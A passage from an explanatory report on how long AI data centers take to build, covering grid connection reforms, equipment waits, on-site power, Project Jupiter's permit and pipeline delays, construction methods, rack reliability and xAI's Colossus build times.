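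FERC then issued separate show-cause orders on June 18, 2026 to all six regional grid operators it oversees. Each operator must justify its current terms or propose better ones. The orders give guidance on what FERC expects but do not impose one national set of terms, as *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, explains. Willkie sees less risk of litigation in this approach than in a national rule.

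According to Hissom, a utility accountant, the orders cover customers of 20 MW or more, encourage co-location with power plants and make large customers pay more of the cost of network upgrades. Hissom also expects the orders to shrink the backlog. They may, but they did not approve any connections. Each operator has to settle its new terms with FERC and then study projects under them, and someone still has to build the substations and lines. Most of Texas is outside FERC's authority over transmission, so developers there depend on state rules.

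A developer should base its schedule on the date in its signed agreement with the utility. A federal reform might bring that date forward, but it would be risky to count on that.

### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Both grid connections and on-site plants need transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which switches circuits on and off and isolates faults. Gas plants need turbines or other generators too. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported these waits in June 2026:

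| Equipment | Reported wait |
|---|---|
| Most critical electrical equipment, including transformers and switchgear | More than a year |
| Main product lines at GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | Three to four years of production already booked |
| Bushings for Reinhausen tap changers, a part inside large transformers | Three to five years |
| Gas turbines | Several years |

These estimates come from a research firm that sells forecasts, and the actual wait depends on the size and model a buyer needs. Even a minor part, such as a bushing, can delay delivery. A bushing carries a conductor safely through the wall of a transformer's tank, and a tap changer adjusts the transformer's voltage. The manufacturer can't deliver the transformer without both.

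Expanding a factory takes two to three years, and Hitachi Energy does not expect its new plant in South Boston, Virginia, announced in September 2025, to operate until 2028. For now, manufacturers allocate their output largely through prepayments, and deposits of 10 to 15% have become normal for on-site power systems. Prepayment favors buyers with plenty of cash. If one buyer drops out, the manufacturer can give that buyer's slot to the next.

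Large developers therefore order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. Suppose a grid study and agreement take 12 months, a transformer takes 36 months to arrive and installing it takes 3. A developer that waits for the agreement before ordering will have its transformer in service after 51 months, compared with 39 if it orders on the day it applies for the connection. The early buyer risks owning a transformer that doesn't suit the final design, although a company with several sites can often use it elsewhere.

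Some developers also buy from Chinese manufacturers, directly or through US companies, when Western suppliers are sold out. Others use prefabricated power equipment, which arrives largely assembled and reduces the need for skilled labor at the site.

### Making power on site

Developers will pay a lot to avoid waiting for the grid because idle computing capacity costs them far more than electricity. One gigawatt used continuously for a year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so if on-site power costs 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, it adds about $440 million a year. Renting out a gigawatt of computing capacity brought in $10 to $13 billion a year in early 2026, or roughly $1 billion a month. Starting one month earlier would therefore earn enough to cover about two years of the extra electricity cost.

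This compares revenue with only one cost, but the gap is wide enough to explain the plans for on-site gas plants that Epoch AI found at three or more of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites.

Developers choose among several kinds of equipment:

| Option | What determines the wait | Main costs and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | A manufacturing slot several years away, then construction | Efficient when paired with a steam turbine, but one failure removes a lot of power |
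| Mobile gas turbines | Whether units are available to buy or rent | More fuel per kilowatt-hour and more pollution to control |
| Gas engines | Factory output, with units arriving in stages | Many machines to maintain, and pollution to control |
| Fuel cells | Factory output, with units arriving in stages | Expensive equipment, regular replacement of parts |
| Batteries | Delivery and a source of electricity to charge them | They store power but don't make any |
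| Flexible demand | The utility's agreement | Lost computing time when the grid is short |

All the gas-fired options need a fuel supply, and they generally need air permits. A plant large enough to power a gigawatt campus usually needs a gas pipeline.

An off-grid site also needs spare generators, because it can't draw on the grid when one fails. Small units make this cheaper. To supply 1 GW with one unit out of service, a developer needs three 500 MW turbines, or 50% more capacity than it uses. With 30 MW units it needs 35, which is only 5% more. (A real plant would probably keep several spares of the smaller size, since with so many machines more than one may be down at once.)

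Batteries are useful mainly alongside another power source. They can smooth sudden swings in a cluster's power use and cover short periods when the grid is under strain. A four-hour battery for a 1 GW site must store 4 GWh. Covering a two-day interruption would take 48 GWh, so a battery cannot replace a power plant or a grid connection. In Memphis, xAI used batteries with turbines and a grid connection.

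Flexible demand means agreeing to use less power when the grid operator asks. A utility can sometimes connect a flexible customer before finishing every upgrade, because the network is short of capacity for only part of the year. A site that had to shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about 1.1% of its computing time. At the rental prices above, that would cost $110 to $150 million per gigawatt, much less than waiting another year. A training run can restart from its last saved state, but frequent interruptions would waste time beyond the shutdown hours.

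Some companies get power sooner by paying for the utility's equipment. Meta is paying the full cost of building and running dedicated power plants through the utility Entergy, and Oracle has a deal with the Michigan utility DTE to supply batteries. This can avoid a dispute over who pays, but the utility may have to order its turbines from the same manufacturers as everyone else. A developer can also buy or lease land that already has a grid connection, usually at a higher price.

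### Project Jupiter's air permit

Project Jupiter is a four-building campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it for Oracle, which will own the computing hardware and run it for OpenAI. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that the campus would have a facility power of 2.2 GW. The campus depends on generating its own electricity, and the original plan was for two gas-fired plants, East and West.

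Under federal pollution rules, a plant of this kind is a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. Major sources need a more demanding permit, which usually takes longer to get. The developers applied for separate permits for the two plants on November 17, 2025. They asked to limit annual emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, to 248.90 tons at East and 249.97 tons at West. West's limit was 60 pounds below the threshold. Counted as a single source, the two plants would have had a combined limit of almost 499 tons, about twice the threshold.

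The New Mexico Environment Department objected in December. It calculated that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and argued that limits so close to the threshold would be unenforceable. East would have had to emit less than half of its potential every year to comply.

New Mexico's environment department accepted Project Jupiter's air permit applications as complete in January. In March it ordered a public hearing and moved its decision from April 22 to July 21 (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). By then it had received about 7,155 comments, and the developers had said they would soon amend their plans. They also had not settled on equipment, and the West application listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

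On April 27 Oracle withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells. Oracle (2026) announced that up to 2.45 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells would replace the turbines and diesel generators. A fuel cell produces electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so it forms far less nitrogen oxide. The new plan's target was about 37 tons a year, more than 90% below the combined limits in the old one.

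According to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), most of the fuel cell units produce 325 kilowatts and some produce 260, so 2.45 GW takes at least 7,500 units, with 2,275 exhaust stacks. The units' power modules need replacing about every five years, so workers would have to service an average of about four units a day for as long as the plant runs. The developers expect the fuel cells to also provide backup power, without separate generators.

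Fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's. If the plant produced its full 2.45 GW all year, it would emit about 0.47 tons per megawatt-hour, similar to an efficient conventional gas plant. The switch to fuel cells therefore addressed the nitrogen oxide threshold, but opponents still had a strong climate objection.

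The new application moved faster at first. The New Mexico Environment Department's document list (2026) shows that the department accepted it as complete on May 27 and published a draft permit on July 29, three months after receiving it. The department's modeling showed no violation of air quality standards. The department had received about 22,500 comments by early July, although it noted reports that some used people's names without their consent.

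The department moved the hearing from October 19 to September 14, but the state's supreme court suspended it in August. An environmental group had argued that a hearing was premature because the gas pipeline had not been approved, according to News From The States. The court at first refused the developers' request to resume part of the process. In mid-September it rejected two challenges to the project and let permitting continue, as KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports.

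Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) described a continuing dispute over the timetable at the end of October. On November 5, almost a year after the first applications, KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (2026) reported that both the state and the developers wanted to postpone the hearing.

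### The missing pipeline and Oracle's dates

The fuel cells chosen in place of turbines still need gas. The planned pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day, or about 4.9 GW of fuel energy. At 50% efficiency, that would produce 2.45 GW of electricity, so the fuel cells could need the pipeline's entire capacity.

A September 2025 contract with the pipeline company Transwestern set August 15, 2026 as the date for gas to start flowing. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced what happened next through FERC's records:

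- January 29, 2026: Transwestern applied to FERC for a fast-track approval.
- March 20: The New Mexico State Land Office refused permission to cross state land.
- April 13: FERC's own staff filed a protest because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. This gave Transwestern 30 days to fix the problem.
- May 13: The 30 days ran out without the sign-off.
- May 15: FERC began a full review and asked for an analysis of routes that avoid state land.

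Transwestern later said in sworn filings that no workable alternative route existed. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the August date was impossible and moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029.

Oracle's public schedule is much earlier. In June, after FERC had started the full review, Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* (2026) still said that customer delivery at the site would begin in the first half of 2027. Other published dates refer to different events:

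| Source | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, June 2026 | First half of 2027 | First delivery to the customer |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Completion of the campus |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 | 2029 | First power |

The gap between Oracle and Knuhtsen's team is one and a half to three years if we compare first delivery with first power. Epoch AI made its projection before FERC began the full review of the pipeline, so the projection doesn't include that delay.

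In September Oracle sent a force majeure notice to a unit of Blue Owl, the asset manager that owns STACK. Companies use such notices to seek relief from contract terms because of events beyond their control. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters report based on an unnamed source, says the notice cited possible delays in securing power, which is Oracle's responsibility under the contract. Oracle can't end the lease, but the notice lets it pay a lower rent for longer if the project is late. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project and earns 9% on it during development, against an expected 11% after completion, a difference of around $60 million a year.

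Oracle said the same day that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule". The notice doesn't disprove this, since a careful tenant might send one as a precaution. But the report gives 2028 as the planned date for the site to come online. Unless that refers to the complete campus, the planned date has already slipped from the first half of 2027 to 2028.

Given the state of the site in late 2026, Oracle looks very unlikely to start delivery by the end of June 2027 as planned. In October, crews were working around the cooling equipment but had not started building the power plant because the developers were still waiting for the air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). To meet the June date, the developers would need to get the permit, install enough fuel cells for the first building and find a supply of gas, all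 within about seven months. A temporary source of electricity could let Oracle deliver a small part of the campus sooner.

The 2029 estimate is less certain because it depends on how long FERC's review takes and whether the state changes its position on the route. If the estimate is roughly right, the air permit no longer determines when the fuel cells can start, because they would still have no gas even if the state issued the permit several months late.

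## Building the data center and bringing the cluster into service

A site with a firm date for electricity can still open late because the building isn't ready. In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (2026), a SemiAnalysis study of construction methods, Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros estimate how long each stage takes for a conventional 50 MW hall in the United States. The first four rows of this table use their estimates.

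| Stage | Typical duration | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Site preparation | 4 to 6 months | Leveling the ground, laying underground lines, pouring foundations |
| Shell | 2.5 to 4.5 months | Putting up the frame, walls and roof |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | 7 to 11 months | Installing switchgear, backup batteries, chillers, pumps and pipes |
| Testing the building | 3 to 8 months | Proving that power and cooling work together |
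| Racks, network and burn-in | About 3 months | Placing and cabling the servers, then running them at full load |

The midpoints of the first four stages add up to about 22 months, within the 18 to 24 months that Bontigui and colleagues give for the whole job, which they count as finished when the hall is ready for servers. The figure in the last row is rougher. Epoch AI assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment, and Abilene's first building took about three months from the first racks to full operation.

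### Which steps overlap

Factories can make wall panels, switchgear and chillers while crews are still preparing the ground, and electricians can start at one end of a building while roofers finish the other. But the developer has to order equipment early, because switchgear and transformers can take 12 to 18 months to arrive. The data center company QTS keeps about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas to store equipment before it knows which building will need it.

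Testing is harder to overlap with other work. Technicians inspect each unit on arrival, switch on each system alone, test it under load, and finally run all the systems together while simulating failures, such as the loss of a power feed. They can do the early tests on the first units while later ones are still arriving. The final test has to wait until every system is ready, and it has to happen on site because the grid connection, generators and batteries come together only there.

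The slowest part is often checking that every sensor and control is wired correctly and reports to the building's management system. A hall with 300 power distribution units and 100 data points on each would need 30,000 checks. Some companies do a first round of checks in the factory. Others test less, which according to Bontigui and colleagues is partly how some projects achieve schedules of six to nine months. A developer that tests less may find faults later, when expensive servers are running.

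### From finished roof to first operation

Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center first operates 150 days after its roof is finished, so a roof finished on March 1 implies first operation on July 29. These five months are much shorter than the estimate in the table above, where equipment and building tests alone take 13.5 months at the midpoints. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI counts to the first sign of live computing in part of a site, while Bontigui and colleagues count until a whole hall passes its tests. Large developers also start installing equipment before the roof is complete, and much of it arrives preassembled.

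The default therefore suits an experienced builder that already has its equipment. For a conventional project by a newer company, it's better to treat 150 days as the shortest plausible time.

### Four ways to build

A developer can convert an existing building, put up a fabric-covered structure, assemble factory-made modules, or construct a conventional hall.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Main risk |
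|---|---|---|---|
| Converted building | Can save up to about 8 months of site and shell work | Avoids much of the shell, but adds alterations | Few suitable buildings have enough power nearby |
| Fabric-covered structure | First structure about 8 weeks after land clearing | A light shell, but one that may need replacing sooner | Less durable, and only the shell is faster |
| Factory-made modules | 12 to 18 months | About $13.5 million per MW | Late design changes, factory queues, transport |
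| Conventional hall | 18 to 24 months | About $14.6 million per MW | Needs the most skilled labor on site |

The speeds and costs in the last two rows are Bontigui and colleagues' estimates for a 50 MW hall, excluding permits and servers.

**Converted buildings.** Nebius, a neocloud, is reusing a former Bridgestone tire plant in Béthune, France, which avoids part of the shell construction and permitting. The electrical and cooling work still has to be done, and it normally takes far longer than the shell, so conversion alone can't explain the 122 days xAI says it took to build its first cluster in a former factory in Memphis.

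**Fabric-covered structures.** Meta stretches fabric over aluminum frames to make halls of about 125,000 square feet. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from the satellite monitoring company SynMax, dates land clearing at one Meta project to April 27, 2025 and the first structures to June 22. Bontigui and colleagues counted eight of these halls at Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, by April 2026, nine months after Meta announced the approach. The first five permanent buildings there had taken two to three years. The fabric halls still needed power, cooling and testing, so the nine months do not measure how long a complete data center takes to build.

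SynMax ranks Meta's fabric-hall project as the fastest in its 2025 data but finds that Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than the industry average. This suggests that the construction method affects speed more than the company does, although Meta may have chosen its easiest sites for the new method.

In Amazon's Project Houdini, workers build the inside of the data hall in a factory, in sections about 45 feet long that include the supports, power and cabling for the racks. Trucks then deliver the sections to the site. This cuts the time for fitting out the hall from as much as 15 weeks to two or three. Amazon aims to have the first server room ready about 25 weeks after construction starts.

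Modules require the developer to settle the design early, and a late change can add about eight weeks. The factories also have queues, and Vertiv, a large supplier, takes more than a year to deliver its modular systems. Loads wider than about 16 feet usually need a bridge review in each state they cross, which takes 7 to 21 days.

Evidence on the quality of factory-built modules is mixed. They should pass more than 95% of inspection points the first time, compared with 60 to 70% for work done on site, but some operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modules had proved unreliable. Repairing modules on site can use up the time saved by building them in a factory.

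A conventional hall gives the developer a durable building and more freedom to change the design during construction. It can also be built quickly. QTS took about 11 months to deliver a steel building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, as part of a 420 MW phase, using a simple single-story design and prefabricated wall panels. CloudHQ's two-story concrete building in Virginia took 18 to 20 months, although it also used prefabricated panels.

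SynMax reviewed 138 US projects due to open in 2025 and found that large campuses often finished as quickly as smaller sites. Large campuses made up 94% of the sample, so the comparison includes few smaller sites. SynMax also found that the median build was five months shorter than its older data had suggested.

### What a faster building is worth

On a 50 MW hall, modules save about $55 million in construction costs. Bontigui and colleagues put the cost of idle Nvidia hardware at about $500,000 per megawatt per month, assuming $30 million of hardware per megawatt loses its value over five years. At that rate, finishing the hall eight months earlier saves a further $200 million.

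This gain disappears if the hall then waits for electricity. It also depends on the developer already owning the accelerators, because the gain comes from reducing the time they spend losing value in a warehouse.

Construction is the smaller part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that land, building and utility work cost $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with $26 billion for servers and networking. At those prices, saving $1.1 million per megawatt on construction reduces the total by only about 3%.

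### Skilled labor

Installing the electrical, cooling and piping systems takes about 12,000 hours of on-site labor per megawatt, or 600,000 hours for a 50 MW hall. Bontigui and colleagues estimate a peak crew of about 300. If all 300 worked 50 hours a week throughout, they would need 40 weeks, or about nine months, the midpoint of the table's range of 7 to 11 months.

At the same rate, a gigawatt of IT power needs 12 million hours of labor, or 6,000 people working full-time for a year. Few places have that many spare electricians and pipefitters. The developer Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers to Abilene, where more than 9,000 people worked at the peak.

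Electricians do 30 to 40% of the work on a data center, and training new ones takes years. Higher pay can bring workers from other states, but that leaves fewer in those states. Bontigui and colleagues expect a national shortage to emerge in 2027, worst in places like Texas and Ohio. Their forecast assumes that the labor required per gigawatt stays the same, so wider use of prefabrication would reduce the shortage.

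Factory workers can wire and test power rooms of the same design while crews at the site are still pouring foundations. Moving this work into factories cuts on-site labor by about 63%, from 12,000 to 4,500 hours per megawatt, and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%. The whole project takes only about 36% less time, because crews still have to prepare the ground, connect the factory-built modules and test the building.

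### From 12 to 18 months to more than four years

Two estimates of how long it takes to build a data center differ widely because they cover different parts of a project. People often say 12 to 18 months, while Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, say it can take more than four years.

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a heavily prefabricated hall takes 12 to 18 months to build from the start of site work. They add 12 to 13 months for permits, which they say cannot overlap with construction, for a total of about 24 to 30 months. A conventional hall takes 30 to 35 months or more on the same basis.

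The four-year figure starts with the purchase of the land. Permits and conventional construction leave at least a year of that time unaccounted for, during which the developer may be waiting for a grid study, changing the zoning, raising money or looking for a customer. A developer may also buy land well before needing it. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the process can take more than four years, so the figure isn't an average.

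A 12-to-18-month schedule is reasonable only if the developer already has the land, permits, design and a place in line for equipment. A promise to open next year should raise doubts if the developer has just bought the land, especially if it hasn't built a data center before.

### The Nebius site in New Jersey

Nebius's New Jersey campus is a good example of a fast shell followed by slower work inside. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. It planned to deliver the first 50 MW phase in four months, using precast concrete and a lot of prefabricated equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the schedule from company statements and satellite images:

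- March 2025: DataOne set targets of 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.
- June: It moved the first delivery to August.
- September: An executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered. Satellite images showed that crews were only then putting the first chillers on the roof, enough for 25 MW.
- October: The first 25 MW was probably delivered, judging by the chillers.
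- December 15: Crews were still installing the second set of chillers.
- January or February 2026: The full 50 MW was probably complete.

The phase therefore took 10 to 11 months from the announcement, six to seven months longer than the four-month plan and four to five months past the public target of September.

Late deliveries from a few suppliers caused the first two months of delay, according to the executive. Installing and testing the equipment then took longer than DataOne expected. The shell had gone up very quickly, but without the second set of chillers the building could support only about half of its planned servers. At the end of 2025 the site had about 25 MW in service instead of the promised 100.

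Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 to 11 months very fast for the industry. The project was late mainly because the original schedule left almost no time for equipment problems, which are common.

### After the racks arrive

After connecting the racks, technicians start burn-in, running the hardware at full load, often for days, so that weak parts fail before anyone depends on them. Finally, the customer or the developer's own team runs acceptance tests to check that the cluster is as fast and reliable as agreed.

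Three kinds of problems commonly delay this stage. Coolant can leak from a loose or faulty fitting, and technicians may have to shut down nearby racks to fix the leak. A bad cable or connector can slow the network or break a link. Some new processors, memory and power supplies also fail in their first weeks, so burn-in is necessary.

Small failure rates matter because a large training run needs many racks to work at the same time. If each rack had a 99% chance of running for a day without a fault, the chance that 100 racks would all do so would be only 37%. Individual racks can therefore be useful for running finished models before the whole cluster is reliable enough for training.

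### Nvidia's first GB200 racks

The GB200 was Nvidia's first widely sold system to connect 72 accelerators in one liquid-cooled rack. Each rack drew 120 to 132 kilowatts, according to TechSpot, which strained existing cooling systems. In late 2024 Nvidia asked its suppliers to change the rack design several times because the chips were overheating, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia redesigns 72-GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat*.

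Customers then began changing their plans. Reuters' *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports* (2025) describes overheating and faulty connections between chips in the first shipments. According to TechPowerUp, Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 of the new chips in Phoenix, but OpenAI asked for older Hopper chips instead because the new racks were late.

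All these accounts rely on reporting by The Information, so they don't confirm one another. Engineers at Nvidia's suppliers provided better confirmation in May 2025, when they described the problems to the Financial Times. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, suppliers had spent several months dealing with overheating, coolant leaks, software bugs and faulty links between chips. Shipments started at the end of the first quarter of 2025.

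The racks were still too unreliable for very large training runs after the production problems were solved. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that even the most advanced operators could not yet carry out such runs. The main hardware problem was the copper backplane that links the 72 accelerators. It remained unreliable even after extensive burn-in, and the tools for finding its faults were poor. Patel and Nishball wanted Nvidia to require stricter tests before suppliers handed over the racks.

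Large training runs were therefore still out of reach about five months after shipments began. This was partly because the software still had to mature, as it must with any new generation. Patel and Nishball expected considerable improvement by the end of 2025.

Leaks also continued. Coolant hose fittings that passed factory stress tests could still leak at the data center, according to a DigiTimes report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September*. Water pressure and plumbing varied between sites, so factory tests couldn't reproduce every condition.

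The new racks also affected buildings still under construction. At Denton, Texas, the developer Core Scientific cited GB200 design changes as one reason it had to redesign infrastructure for CoreWeave. Permits, weather and construction problems also contributed to the delay. In late October 2025, satellite images showed several buildings there without chillers, two months before Core Scientific was due to finish delivering 250 MW to CoreWeave.

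### Later generations

The next version, the GB300, went more smoothly because Nvidia changed less. Nvidia had planned a new circuit board but kept the GB200's design after two suppliers reported installation problems. Manufacturers found no major obstacles during early production in 2025. However, keeping the old design meant technicians could not replace one faulty GPU on its own, which the new board would have allowed.

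Vera Rubin, which went on sale in 2026, keeps the same basic rack but removes the cables from inside its computing trays, each of which was a possible point of failure. A GB300 tray took about 100 minutes to assemble. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that a Vera Rubin tray is 18 times faster to assemble, which would be under six minutes. An Nvidia executive told Fast Company Middle East that assembly takes five minutes and has a 95% chance of being right the first time. Most of this time is saved in the factory, though simpler trays should also make repairs faster at the data center.

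SemiAnalysis expected Vera Rubin production to increase much faster than production of the first Blackwell racks, partly because Nvidia had already learned how to make the copper backplane work. Rubin's sales of $20 billion in its first quarter support that forecast. But sales don't measure how quickly customers finished testing their clusters, and Rubin depends on liquid cooling even more than Blackwell does.

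Nvidia's next major rack redesign, Kyber, has reportedly been delayed to 2028. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, attributes the delay to problems with the large circuit board that connects the parts of the rack. Nvidia also dropped a temporary alternative after customers objected. A developer that designs a hall around Kyber should therefore allow extra time for delivery and testing, or make sure the building can take the current rack instead.

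## How fast Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 were built

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are the two AI data centers that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. People often cite them as proof that a developer can bring a huge cluster into service in months. Satellite images mostly support this, but the best-known build times cover only part of the work, and xAI ran the data centers on gas turbines long before it had enough grid power. SpaceX has owned both sites since it acquired xAI in February 2026.

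### Colossus 1 by date

xAI decided in April 2024 to build its own data center, according to TeslaMagz, which covered the launch of the company's Grok 3 model. It chose an empty Electrolux appliance factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to April 24, when a new road appeared at the site. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, writes that xAI selected Memphis only in June. Crews were already at work by then, so June is probably when the choice became public.

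| Date | Event | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | Work starts at the factory | None |
| Mid-June to mid-July | First rack arrives | Unknown |
| July | Training begins | Unknown |
| August 11 | About 25,000 GPUs in service | 35 MW |
| September 2 | Musk announces 100,000 GPUs | 139 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 GPUs in service | 278 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | 30,000 newer B200 chips added | 340 MW |

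The power figures are from Epoch AI, and the date of the first rack is inferred from two other sources. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s xAI supercomputer gets 150MW power boost* dates the launch to July 2024, and NVIDIA (2024) reported that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If training began at launch, the first rack arrived between June 12 and July 12, 2024.

The original cluster fills four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each, so the August estimate corresponds to one full hall. If both estimates are right, xAI brought the other three into service within 22 days.

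### The 122-day, 19-day and 92-day claims

All three figures come from companies with an interest in looking fast.

| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days | Elon Musk, September 2024 | Start of the project to 100,000 GPUs online |
| 19 days | NVIDIA, October 2024 | First rack to first training, on an unstated number of GPUs |
| 92 days | xAI, February 2025 | Growth from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs |

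The 122-day claim is about right. Counting back 122 days from Musk's announcement on September 2 gives a start date of May 3. Epoch AI puts the start nine days earlier, which makes the total 131 days.

It is less clear whether xAI could run all 100,000 GPUs at once in September. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies Memphis, did not approve 150 MW for the site until November 7 (Camacho, 2024, *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’*). Fortune (2025) reported two months later that the new grid service was still not online, so TechRadar can't be quite right that the approval let xAI run all its GPUs together for the first time. In the meantime, xAI powered its GPUs mainly with its own generators.

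Later accounts have exaggerated how much xAI built in 122 days. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) write in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, a SemiAnalysis study, that xAI built 300 MW in that time, about twice what the site had at that point. xAI took almost ten months to reach 278 MW.

The 19 days cover only the last part of the build. A developer could use the figure to estimate how soon the first racks in a finished hall can start running, but not how long a full cluster takes to commission.

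xAI made the 92-day claim at the launch of Grok 3, as Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches Grok-3* reports. If the count began on September 2, the cluster reached 200,000 GPUs on December 3. Epoch AI puts that milestone at February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after September 2. Epoch AI's date rests partly on xAI's own report that day of jobs using more than 150,000 GPUs, so the chips may have been in service earlier.

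The expansion was already under way on October 28, when NVIDIA described it, and 92 days from that date ends on January 28. Either the cluster was complete some weeks before Epoch AI's date, or xAI's 92-day figure excludes the early part of the expansion, perhaps because xAI started counting only when it began installing the second 100,000 GPUs. For planning, 168 days is the safer figure.

### Colossus 2 by date

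xAI started Colossus 2 in early 2025, again around an existing building, this time a warehouse of about a million square feet. The dates and power estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Date | Stage | IT power | Days since previous stage | Days since clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing begins beside the warehouse | None | – | 0 |
| October 19, 2025 | First cluster, about 110,000 GB200 chips | 239 MW | 233 | 233 |
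| April 6, 2026 | Second cluster, 110,000 GB300 chips | 490 MW | 169 | 402 |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300 chips | 946 MW | 70 | 472 |

The campus took about 15.5 months to go from land clearing to 946 MW. Multiplying by Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.4 gives a facility power of about 690 MW in April and 1,320 MW in June. Facility power therefore passed a gigawatt between 13 and 15.5 months after clearing began.

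The last interval doesn't mean that xAI can build 456 MW in 70 days, because crews were already adding cooling equipment, batteries and turbines for the later stages by January, while the first cluster was running. The evidence for the June figure is also less direct than for the earlier ones. Epoch AI calculated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough generation for about 900 MW, and inferred that SpaceX had installed the chips it was planning. Two weeks earlier, SpaceX had said only that it expected to complete this expansion.

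In its share offering filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX gives much shorter times of 91 days for the first cluster and 64 for the second, but doesn't say when either count started. Counting back 91 days from October 19 gives July 20. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report that some racks were in place in July, so the 91 days probably begin with the installation of the computers. For the second cluster, counting back 64 days from April 6 gives February 1, more than three months after the first cluster entered service. Both figures leave out months of preparation.

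The filing compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on empty land. xAI started with an existing building at both sites, so the comparison exaggerates its lead.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a third figure, "six months", counting from xAI's purchase of the site on March 7, 2025 to August 22. By then they could see 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. They compare the six months with 15 months for OpenAI's campus in Abilene. The first cluster at Colossus 2 came into service about two months after the chillers.

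On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI still estimated Colossus 2's capacity at 946 MW. By the end of the month it had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which moved Colossus 2 past Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the site with the most IT power. The revision doesn't show when the extra 300 MW came into service, which may have been at any time since mid-June.

### Buildings in four or five months

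SpaceX has since started constructing its own buildings at Colossus 2. The first, MiniHard, is also its first AI data center built from scratch. Its frame started going up in March 2026, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to reach 450 to 500 MW in about five months. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) expect another building to take about four months, on a plot called Gun Range just across the state line in Mississippi.

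The four-month figure is a forecast, since SpaceX had only recently bought the plot. The five-month figure covers the period from when the frame goes up to the end of construction, so it excludes buying the land, designing the building and preparing the ground. The computers may take longer to be ready than the building.

Epoch AI described a third building, probably MiniHard, that had half its roof in place on June 15. In August it projected that this building would be complete in February 2027 and would add 585 MW, bringing the campus to 1,531 MW. Epoch AI has since added 300 MW to its estimate, about half of that increase. If the new capacity is in MiniHard, roughly half of the building was running about eight months after its frame started going up, which would still be very fast.

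### How xAI saved time

By using the empty factory and the warehouse, xAI avoided most of the site preparation and shell construction, which normally take 6 to 10 months. The factory had an industrial grid connection, but only 8 MW was available when the computers first started up, according to TechRadar. That is about 6% of the 139 MW that 100,000 GPUs needed.

xAI also had chips early. Hetzner reports that it took over Nvidia chips already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. A developer without a sister company in the same line would have had to wait for its own order. At Colossus 2, xAI had an allocation from Nvidia before it had raised all the money to pay for the chips.

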